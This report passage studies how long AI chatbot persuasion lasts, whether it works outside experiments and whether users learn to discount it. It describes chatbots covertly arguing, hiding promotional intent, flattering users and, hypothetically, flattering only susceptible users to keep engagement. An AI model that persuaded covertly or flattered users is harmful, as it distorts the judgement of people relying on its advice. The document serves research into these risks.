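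## Do the effects last, and do they appear outside experiments?

When correction fails and a chatbot keeps influencing its users, the harm depends on how long the influence lasts. Most experiments measure opinions within minutes of the conversation. If people soon return to their earlier opinions, or rarely have such conversations in everyday life, persuasive capability may matter less than these experiments suggest.

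When the effects of persuasion fade, they do less harm, but the incentive to persuade remains. Users click thumbs-up while the influence is fresh, and Meta judged new versions of its AI characters after seven days. Measures taken this early reward influence that wears off in a month as much as influence that lasts. Some harm also continues after the opinion that caused it has faded. A man persuaded to put his savings into his cousin's restaurant may have doubts a month later, after the money is gone.

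### How quickly opinions drift back

Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the 2025 British experiments for their views again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o, and 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. In the US election experiment, Donald Trump's supporters had moved almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. About a third of that shift remained after a month, according to David Rand in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). That would leave a little over 1 point. Rand added that social scientists rarely find any effect a month later.

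The contest between AI and expert persuaders had a much longer follow-up: in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, indistinguishable from zero.

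The AI's lead over people therefore shrank from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp. The AI kept about a seventh of its effect and the humans kept about a twentieth, but the human figure is too uncertain to show that AI's influence fades more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues also saw no sign that the AI's effect had faded faster. Faster fading was plausible because long, rapid replies may leave people less time to think of counterarguments, and opinions that people adopt with little thought tend not to last. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but they analysed it with the same statistical models as the immediate results.

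The two follow-ups suggest that influence fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If only 40% of the effect remained after each month, 12.9 pp would fall to 0.13 pp after five months, well below the researchers' confidence interval. The comparison is rough because the projects used different models and issues, but a small part of the influence may last much longer than the rest.

About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received another £1 and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. But the charity kept the money from the first, and a temporary effect is enough for a persuader who needs someone to act only once.

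### Beliefs that held up better

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that people who discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI believed in it less, and that the reduction held for two months.

A later study of such conversations, *Just the Facts* (2026), tested what makes them work. The AI was clearly less effective when researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. When they dropped the instruction to persuade but let it give relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the standard instructions.

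Those are immediate effects, but they suggest why the change might last. Someone who has learned why a theory fails can recall the reason the next time it comes up. If so, influence through good reasons should outlast influence through flattery or pressure, which would be reassuring. However, the AI in the contest with experts also relied on facts, and its effect shrank by six sevenths. Perhaps this is because people hear the other side of a policy debate every week from friends and the news, while few hear a fresh case for a conspiracy theory they have dropped.

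A small study in Hong Kong found that chatbots' effect on people's moral judgments had not faded after two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One such act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed half of the acts with a neutral chatbot and the other half with a chatbot that secretly tried to move their ratings. The second chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below.

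Among the 47 people who returned after about two weeks, average ratings of the acts where the chatbot had argued for leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and were 6.81 at the follow-up. The later drop was not statistically significant, though Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing. Ratings in the neutral condition also fell by 0.20 over the two weeks. After subtracting the change in the neutral condition, the effect is 0.47 points both times, so it neither grew nor faded.

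Because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, some of the change could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme when people answer again. The neutral condition only partly controls for this, since its ratings averaged about 5.5 and shifts in high and low answers would have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. The chatbot also had a modest immediate effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, but by the researchers' main measure this effect was gone two weeks later.

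*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* bears more directly on chatbots that agree with their users, because it tested an AI told either to strengthen or to weaken people's existing political views. Conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that the AI could make them more confident. In the experiments on personal conflicts, by contrast, a chatbot that took people's side left them much surer that they were right. People may have less to gain from reassurance about housing policy than about a quarrel with a friend. Cheng and colleagues measured that extra certainty only right after the conversation, so it could also fade within weeks.

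### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

All of these studies began with a conversation that the researchers had arranged. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people use a chatbot as they liked. He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
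- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

This experiment comes closest to everyday use of any on political persuasion. People chose what to talk about over eight weeks, instead of being limited to one subject for a few minutes, and the chatbot had to wait for an opening.

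The openly persuasive conversation had an effect of 21 points, which is within the range of 12 to 22 that Chen and colleagues, including Kalla, found in their survey experiments. These participants were therefore about as easy to persuade as the usual ones, so unusual stubbornness is unlikely to explain the covert chatbot's weak result. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

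The average effect is compatible with two explanations. If the policy came up in everyone's conversations, covert argument was about a tenth as effective as open argument, so users have some protection even while the chatbot is arguing with them. If the policy came up for only one person in ten, an effect of 0.34 standard deviations on those people would produce the same average. The covert chatbot would then have been almost as persuasive as the open one whenever it had the chance to argue, and users would be protected only because they rarely talk about economic policy.

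Fading can't explain the whole gap. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than any effect the covert chatbot had in the first weeks. But even if 60% of the covert effect had already faded, the original total would have been only 0.085 standard deviations, about a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If the three groups were equal in size, each would have about 1,050 people, and the margin of error would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's initial views. The true effect of covert argument could therefore be zero or more than three times the estimate, but it would still be well below 0.36.

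We can learn much less about flattery from this experiment, because Kalla's chatbot argued against the user's view, whereas training on approval mostly teaches a chatbot to agree. In the earlier experiments on advice, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict in the person's own life had large effects. After eight weeks, a user might hold the same view on taxes but have become surer of a bad investment or more attached to the chatbot, and a question about economic policy would not detect either change.

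The chatbot also followed a fixed instruction to wait for the topic to come up. A chatbot trained on engagement could learn to raise subjects that keep the user talking. If influence depends on how often the right subject comes up, this could matter more than skill in argument. Kalla compared covert with open persuasion, not weaker with stronger models, so the results can't show whether a more persuasive model would have changed people's views more.

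### Getting people into a conversation

Unlike a covert chatbot, a political campaign can be openly persuasive, but it first has to get people to reply. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures opinions under "enforced exposure", where participants have no real choice about receiving the message.

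Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterms used AI to hold text conversations with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gives a vendor its speeches, press releases and website, and the vendor's chatbot draws on this material instead of searching the open web. The chatbot texts voters, records what they care about and sometimes tries to change their minds.

Vector Political, a firm that works for Democrats, said it had sent more than 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. That is about one conversation for every 86 texts. The share of voters who replied was probably higher, since a campaign may text the same person several times.

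Even if those conversations had been as persuasive as the ones in experiments, they would have changed few votes. In the US election experiment, about one person in 25 switched their voting intention. At that rate, 35,000 conversations would have changed about 1,400 voting intentions across all the campaigns involved. If two thirds of the effect faded within a month, perhaps 500 of those changes would remain. A shift of that size could decide a very close local race but would be very unlikely to decide a national election.

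The firm may not have used the most persuasive approach either. It says it trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks about the voter's experiences and listens without judgement. In the British experiments, models told to use this technique changed opinions less than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Campaigns may accept the smaller effect if a friendlier manner gets more people to reply.

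### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns and their allies spent more than $187 million promoting nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Republicans sponsored most of the ads and lost heavily. The Texas Democrat James Talarico won even though one ad made him appear to deface a Bible with a crayon.

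Tadepalli reasons that if AI advertising had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence that AI had no effect, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The polls would already reflect any opinions that changed before they were taken, so the comparison can show only a late swing. Some of the advertisements may also have failed because voters found them too absurd to believe, which wouldn't show that AI persuasion fails in general.

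The result is even less informative about chatbots, because an AI-generated video is an advertisement, not a conversation. Vector's text conversations were on the Democratic side, so any effect would have moved results in the direction of the polling error. But there were far too few conversations to explain a four-point error.

Foreign influence campaigns also seem to have achieved little. The network analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Tadepalli cites a similar pattern in OpenAI's first report on such operations, where none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. But successful operations are harder to notice than failed ones. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore,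 told CNA that some attempts may not have come to light.

### Covert accounts on Reddit

Covert AI accounts can reach real people by posting in forums where people already argue. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, 34 AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without disclosing that they were AI. The AI inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts and tailored its comments to them. Some accounts claimed professional expertise or personal trauma.

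The experiment was already over when moderators and users objected. Its accounts had taken part in real discussions for four months, without the difficulty campaigns have in getting people to reply. This suggests that scarce attention doesn't always protect people from AI persuasion.

But users of this forum are unusual because they have asked for counterarguments. Even a high success rate there would be weak evidence about voters who ignore a text message. The forum is more relevant to chatbots, because someone who asks a chatbot whether a plan is sensible has also invited a response and intends to read it.

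### Is laboratory persuasion misleading?

Kalla's participants readily changed their minds when an AI openly argued with them after eight weeks of ordinary use. Laboratory experiments therefore seem to measure correctly what happens in a persuasive conversation, but their results are misleading if someone assumes that most people will have one. The evidence supports this claim, which is narrower than Tadepalli's view that persuasion in a study doesn't translate into persuasion in the real world.

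Laboratory results probably overstate chatbots' influence on elections, because few people ask a chatbot to challenge their politics. They may be a better guide to chatbots' influence on decisions about health, money or relationships, since many more people ask for advice on those subjects. OpenAI's withdrawn update showed that a chatbot can win people's approval by flattering them in ordinary use, but not how many of those users made worse decisions or how long any effect lasted.

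### Does daily use renew a fading effect?

Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may hear the same encouragement again before the last dose has worn off. If each day's conversation has the same small effect, e, and a share s of the accumulated influence survives until the next day, the total rises towards

e / (1 − s).

If 40% of an effect survives 30 days, the share that survives each day, s, is about 0.97, and the total effect of daily use approaches 33 times the effect of one day. A chatbot that shifted someone's view by 0.1 points a day would eventually hold it about 3.3 points from where it started. If the person stopped using the chatbot, most of that shift would disappear within two months.

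Kalla's result suggests how large the daily effect of covert political argument might be. The table assumes his chatbot had the same small effect every day and extends the total of 0.034 standard deviations to longer periods, under three assumptions about fading. In the middle row, a seventh of each day's influence is permanent and the rest fades fast enough to leave 40% of the total after a month.

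| How influence fades | After eight weeks | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% survives each month | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A seventh lasts for good | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| No fading | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

If influence keeps fading at the rate of the first month, eight weeks is long enough to see most of the effect that continued use would ever have. If a seventh of the influence lasts, the effect keeps growing but takes about five years to match that of one open conversation. The chatbot would pass that level in less than two years only if its influence didn't fade at all, which the follow-ups make unlikely for political opinions.

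The calculation probably overstates the growth in one respect, because a chatbot will run out of new arguments on a single policy. It could understate the growth for subjects that come up more often. A user might discuss an economic policy a few times in eight weeks, but someone who is unhappy at work might discuss their job every evening.

People may also respond differently as they get used to a chatbot. In the four-week study by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of a warm chatbot partly wore off, but sadness at the end of conversations grew faster with the warm versions. Repetition seems to weaken some effects and strengthen others, so researchers can't use a single conversation or a political experiment to predict what months of flattery would do.

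### A trial of repeated influence

Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects of persuasion. A trial could test this for sycophancy, a kind of influence that approval rewards. Each week for three months, participants would tell a chatbot how long they expected one of their own tasks to take, such as finishing an essay or painting a room. People often underestimate this, so a sycophantic chatbot would have mistaken estimates to agree with, and the mistakes would do little harm.

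The researchers would randomly assign people to three groups. In the first, the chatbot would call the estimate realistic every week. In the second, it would do so only in the first week, and then ask in later weeks what might cause delays. The third group would use the frank version throughout. In each weekly session, participants would give a new estimate before the chatbot replied, and the researchers would later compare these estimates with the time the task actually took.

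Those estimates would show how much of the previous weeks' influence remained. If weekly flattery only renewed a fading effect, people's estimates would be too optimistic by about the same amount each time. If the effect built up, their errors would grow. If people learned from missed deadlines, their errors would shrink despite the flattery. The group flattered only once would show how quickly the effect fades without repetition.

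After three months, everyone would switch to the frank version, and the researchers would collect estimates again one, three and six months later. This would show whether the influence fades without continued exposure or has become a habit of thought.

To test the amplification argument, the researchers would repeat the trial with an older model and a newer, more persuasive one. Both would give the same verdict on each estimate, but each would justify it in its own way. If the argument is right, the newer model's flattery would cause larger errors, and perhaps errors that last longer after the switch.

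## Do users learn to discount what chatbots say?

People could also learn to see through flattery after months of it. For the danger to level off, users have to become warier as models become more persuasive. They might do so after someone warns them or a chatbot disappoints them, and some might stop using it altogether.

### Labels and warnings

The simplest warning is a label that names AI as the author, which the European Union's AI Act requires for some content. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.7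 percentage points on average. The AI label made no detectable difference to the increase, although 95% of the people who saw the label believed it.

Earlier research gave more reason to expect labels to work. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which readers rated arguments as less persuasive, or their source as less competent, when they thought an AI was the author. But people can rate a message poorly and still be persuaded by it.

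A label also gives users no information about motives. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. All 3,208 participants then talked with a model meant to change their political views. Those who got the warning changed their views about half as much as those who did not. Telling people which side the model would take had no detectable extra effect. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

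In two other experiments, researchers disclosed the AI's aim and found that doing so had no clear effect. In *Just the Facts*, conversations with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points with the standard instructions, and by 9.1 points when the researchers announced beforehand that the AI would try to change people's minds.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether warning shoppers about a chatbot's promotion changes what they choose. They let 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a Kindle book to receive, and secretly picked a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search engine and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot told to promote those books. When the researchers warned people about the chatbot's promotion and labelled the sponsored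 books, the share was 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop.

The table puts the four results on a common scale. All but Orchinik and Rand's are rough conversions of the published figures, and their intervals ignore uncertainty about the size of the original effect. For the books, the effect is how far the share of sponsored choices exceeds the 20% expected by chance.

| Study | What the researchers told people | Change in the AI's effect | 95% interval |
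|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote this message | +1% | −18% to +20% |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be set to persuade and may be one-sided | −48% | −60% to −37% |
| *Just the Facts* | The AI will try to change your mind | −16% | −56% to +23% |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot will promote some books, which carry a label | −14% | −30% to +3% |

The conspiracy experiment was too small to give a precise answer, but the results for labels and books don't fit well with a reduction of half. Warnings may matter more for some questions than for others. There are good arguments on both sides of housing policy, so people who know they are hearing only one side have a reason to hold back from agreeing. Evidence against a conspiracy theory is equally good whether or not the AI is trying to persuade. Someone who accepts a promoted book loses little if it sounds enjoyable.

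None of these experiments tested whether a warning works against flattery. In Orchinik and Rand's work, people mostly faced AI arguments against what they already thought. A warning may work less well against praise, because people don't much want to dismiss it.

Orchinik and Rand also found that the warning didn't significantly change people's general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. So a company could probably show such a warning without driving users away. But the result could also mean that people applied the lesson only to that conversation. The researchers measured opinions right afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether the warning would still protect people a week later.

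### Noticing influence and resisting it

Without a warning, people often don't notice that a chatbot is steering them. In the book experiments, only 22% of the people who talked with the openly promotional chatbot reported any bias. That fell to 15% when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent. The chatbot sold fewer sponsored books when it hid its intent, but its rate of 40.7% was still nearly twice the search engine's. If users react badly only to persuasion they notice, training on their reactions could favour hidden persuasion.

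After the experiment, people could keep their book or take $1, and about a third chose the book. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the groups whose chatbot had promoted books, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, so most people who had chosen their book still kept it. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the sponsorship labels all along, which suggests that many of them had not registered the labels.

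Noticing a bias may not be enough to resist it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans discuss political topics and a city budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. About 54% of those who talked with a biased version recognized the bias, but it influenced them about as much as it did the others. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected in some comparisons. Neither recognition of the bias nor knowledge of AI was randomly assigned, and the groups were small.

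Teaching people about AI has shown some benefit. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model being trained. The exercise lowered their odds of being persuaded by an AI and improved their self-reported AI literacy. But neither the gain in literacy nor trust in AI explained why they were harder to persuade, so it isn't clear what a course would need to teach.

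### Learning from experience

People could also learn from a chatbot's mistakes without being warned. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this on psychology students. In their most demanding experiment, each student answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The assistant was either right about all of the first four or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that students had been, on average, 95% sure of.

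The researchers told half the students the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many of those who talked with the assistant gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

| Feedback | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

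With feedback, students became much more cautious about a bad assistant within a few minutes. Without it, they followed a bad assistant about as often as a good one (38% versus 48%, a difference that could easily be chance). In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the assistants that had made mistakes as wrong more often, but were no less likely to follow their advice.

Users get quick feedback on a program a chatbot writes, but not on its career advice, because the results take longer to appear and depend on many other things. Users are therefore likely to learn least about the kinds of advice where their approval is also the least reliable guide to quality.

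The 67% figure raises a different concern. Students who had seen the assistant proved right four times were the most likely to be talked out of a correct answer. If newer models are right more often, users have good reason to discount them less, so any influence that remains will meet less resistance.

In the effort-split model, suppose skill at influence, k, is 2 and skill at helping, a, rises from 1 to 2. If users keep discounting half of the influence, the amount that reaches them falls from 0.71 to 0.45, because the chatbot shifts effort towards helping. But if the better help leads them to discount only a fifth, the amount rises from 0.71 to 1.00. Users would still get more help than before.

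Jones and colleagues also found that students relied more on AI advisers than on human ones (83% against 65%), and that flattering the student was the tactic most closely associated with success. Even with feedback, students couldn't tell whether a bad assistant was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose. The sessions were short and used a model told to persuade, so they are better evidence of how people learn than of how much they have learned from years of using chatbots.

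### Weeks of ordinary use

Longer studies give little sign that using chatbots is enough to make people warier of them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. People came to see the model as more competent and useful and felt closer to it, whether or not it had any information about them. In Kalla's experiment, people who had used a chatbot for eight weeks still shifted by 21 percentage points when an AI openly argued with them.

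The four-week study of warm and cold chatbots looks more encouraging for sceptics, because the warm versions lost most of their lead in how engaging people found them. Kirk and colleagues found that only about half of this came from people tiring of warmth, and the rest from people growing to like the cold versions. Ratings of helpfulness hardly changed. The researchers conclude that short-term ratings, like those used in training, overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. A company could correct for that by collecting ratings later, but people who enjoy a chatbot less don't necessarily believe it less.

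In another four-week trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Average use stayed at a little over five minutes a day throughout, but participants were following instructions, so this can't show whether they would otherwise have lost interest. The main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who used ChatGPT more were more dependent on it, though the study can't show which led to which.

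No published study appears to have tracked people's susceptibility to chatbots over many months. The dataset *Talk2AI* (2026) comes closest in design. It contains conversations from 770 Italian adults over four waves and a measure of persuasion after every session, so researchers could use it to check whether the same people became harder to persuade.

### Who leaves and who stays

Users who dislike a chatbot's behaviour can stop using it, which hurts the company more than their scepticism does. But users don't all dislike the same things. In April 2025, people complained that an update to GPT-4o had made it flatter them. In August, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth. Within days, OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers.

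The flattering update had been removed long before the protests, so the protesters weren't necessarily defending flattery. We also can't tell from the protests how many users felt this way, since people who were happy with the change had no reason to speak up. But the protests do show that behaviour some users find off-putting can be the reason others stay.

Because of these differences, the average effect can fall while some users are harmed more. In a hypothetical example, 100 people each use a frank chatbot for 5 minutes a day. The company then switches to a flattering one. At first, everyone uses it for 6 minutes a day, and it distorts their judgement by 5 points. Over time, 90 of them learn to discount the flattery, which then distorts their judgement by only 1 point. They also find it slightly annoying and cut their use to 4.8 minutes. The other 10 grow attached and use the chatbot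 for 11 minutes a day, and it distorts their judgement by 10 points.

| Situation | Average distortion among users (points) | Total minutes a day | Minutes per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank chatbot | 0 | 500 | 5.0 |
| Flattering chatbot, at first | 5.0 | 600 | 6.0 |
| After 90 people learn to discount it | 1.9 | 542 | 5.4 |
| After 30 of those 90 leave | 2.3 | 398 | 5.7 |
| Chatbot flatters only the ten | 1.0 | 560 | 5.6 |

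Once the 90 users have learned to discount what the chatbot says, an experiment would find that the average effect had fallen by more than half. But the harm to the other ten has doubled, and the flattering chatbot still gets more use than the frank one, so a company that looks only at engagement has no reason to switch back.

Users leaving is a stronger check, if the company counts it. Once nine of the 90 have left, total use falls below what the frank chatbot would get. But minutes per remaining user go up, because light users are the ones who leave. A measure like Meta's engagement depth, which excludes anyone who has stopped using the product, could therefore make the loss look like an improvement. The ten would also supply a larger share of the conversations available for training, 28% of the minutes instead of 20%.

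The last row is worse for the ten users who respond to flattery because nothing protects them. A chatbot that can identify them, like those Williams and colleagues trained, flatters only them and gives everyone else frank answers. Nobody has a reason to leave, so total use is higher than when it flatters everyone, and the average distortion is only 1 point.

Real use is similarly uneven. The heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged nearly 28 minutes a day, as much as five typical participants combined. Reactions to persuasion vary too. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with chatbots that gave the same facts but appealed to different values. The chatbots shifted average preferences in the intended direction, but a third of conservatives resisted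 the one that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. The study was small and exploratory, covered only one issue, and lost about a third of its recruits before they finished.

### Does wariness carry over to the next model?

Companies replace their models every few months, but a user who has learned that chatbots tend to agree with their users can apply this to any new model. If the user has only learned to ignore one model's exclamation marks and compliments, they may be unprepared for a successor that flatters more subtly, for example by asking admiring questions.

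Suppose that during each model's life, users learn to discount half of the influence that still gets through. If none of this discount carries over to the next model, they discount 50% by the end of every model's life. If half of it carries over, they reach 63% by the end of the second model's life but never exceed 67%. If all of it carries over, they reach 75% by the end of the second model's life and 88% by the end of the third.

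In the effort-split model, this last pattern would be just enough to hold the influence on users at the end of each chatbot model's life at 0.71 if skill at influence doubled from 2 to 4 to 8 while skill at helping stayed at 1. If users carried over any less of their discounting, that influence would grow.

Warnings seem to work across different chatbots and kinds of appeal. Orchinik and Rand used nearly the same warning with GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.5, and with both factual and emotional appeals, and found no significant variation in how well it worked. But their participants read it just before the conversation. The studies described here don't test whether people apply what they learn from experience with one chatbot to another, because they all kept each person with one chatbot.

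An extension of the experiment on wrong assistants could test whether wariness carries over to a new assistant. After four wrong answers with feedback, students would move to a second assistant built on a newer model, with a different name and style. Researchers would compare them with students who had not used the first assistant. If wariness carries over, the experienced students should give up fewer correct answers. The second assistant should also be right about half the time, so that researchers can check whether students still accept good advice. Students who rejected everything it said would have learned to distrust AI, which would protect them from influence but also deprive them of useful help.

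A fixed test of every release could also show whether the public is becoming warier, because each round would include the same old model. Researchers would need to add a fixed set of messages written by people, to account for changes in politics and in who takes part. If the old model became less persuasive from round to round and the human messages did not, people would be learning to discount AI. The newest models' results would then show whether people were learning fast enough to offset the gains in persuasiveness.
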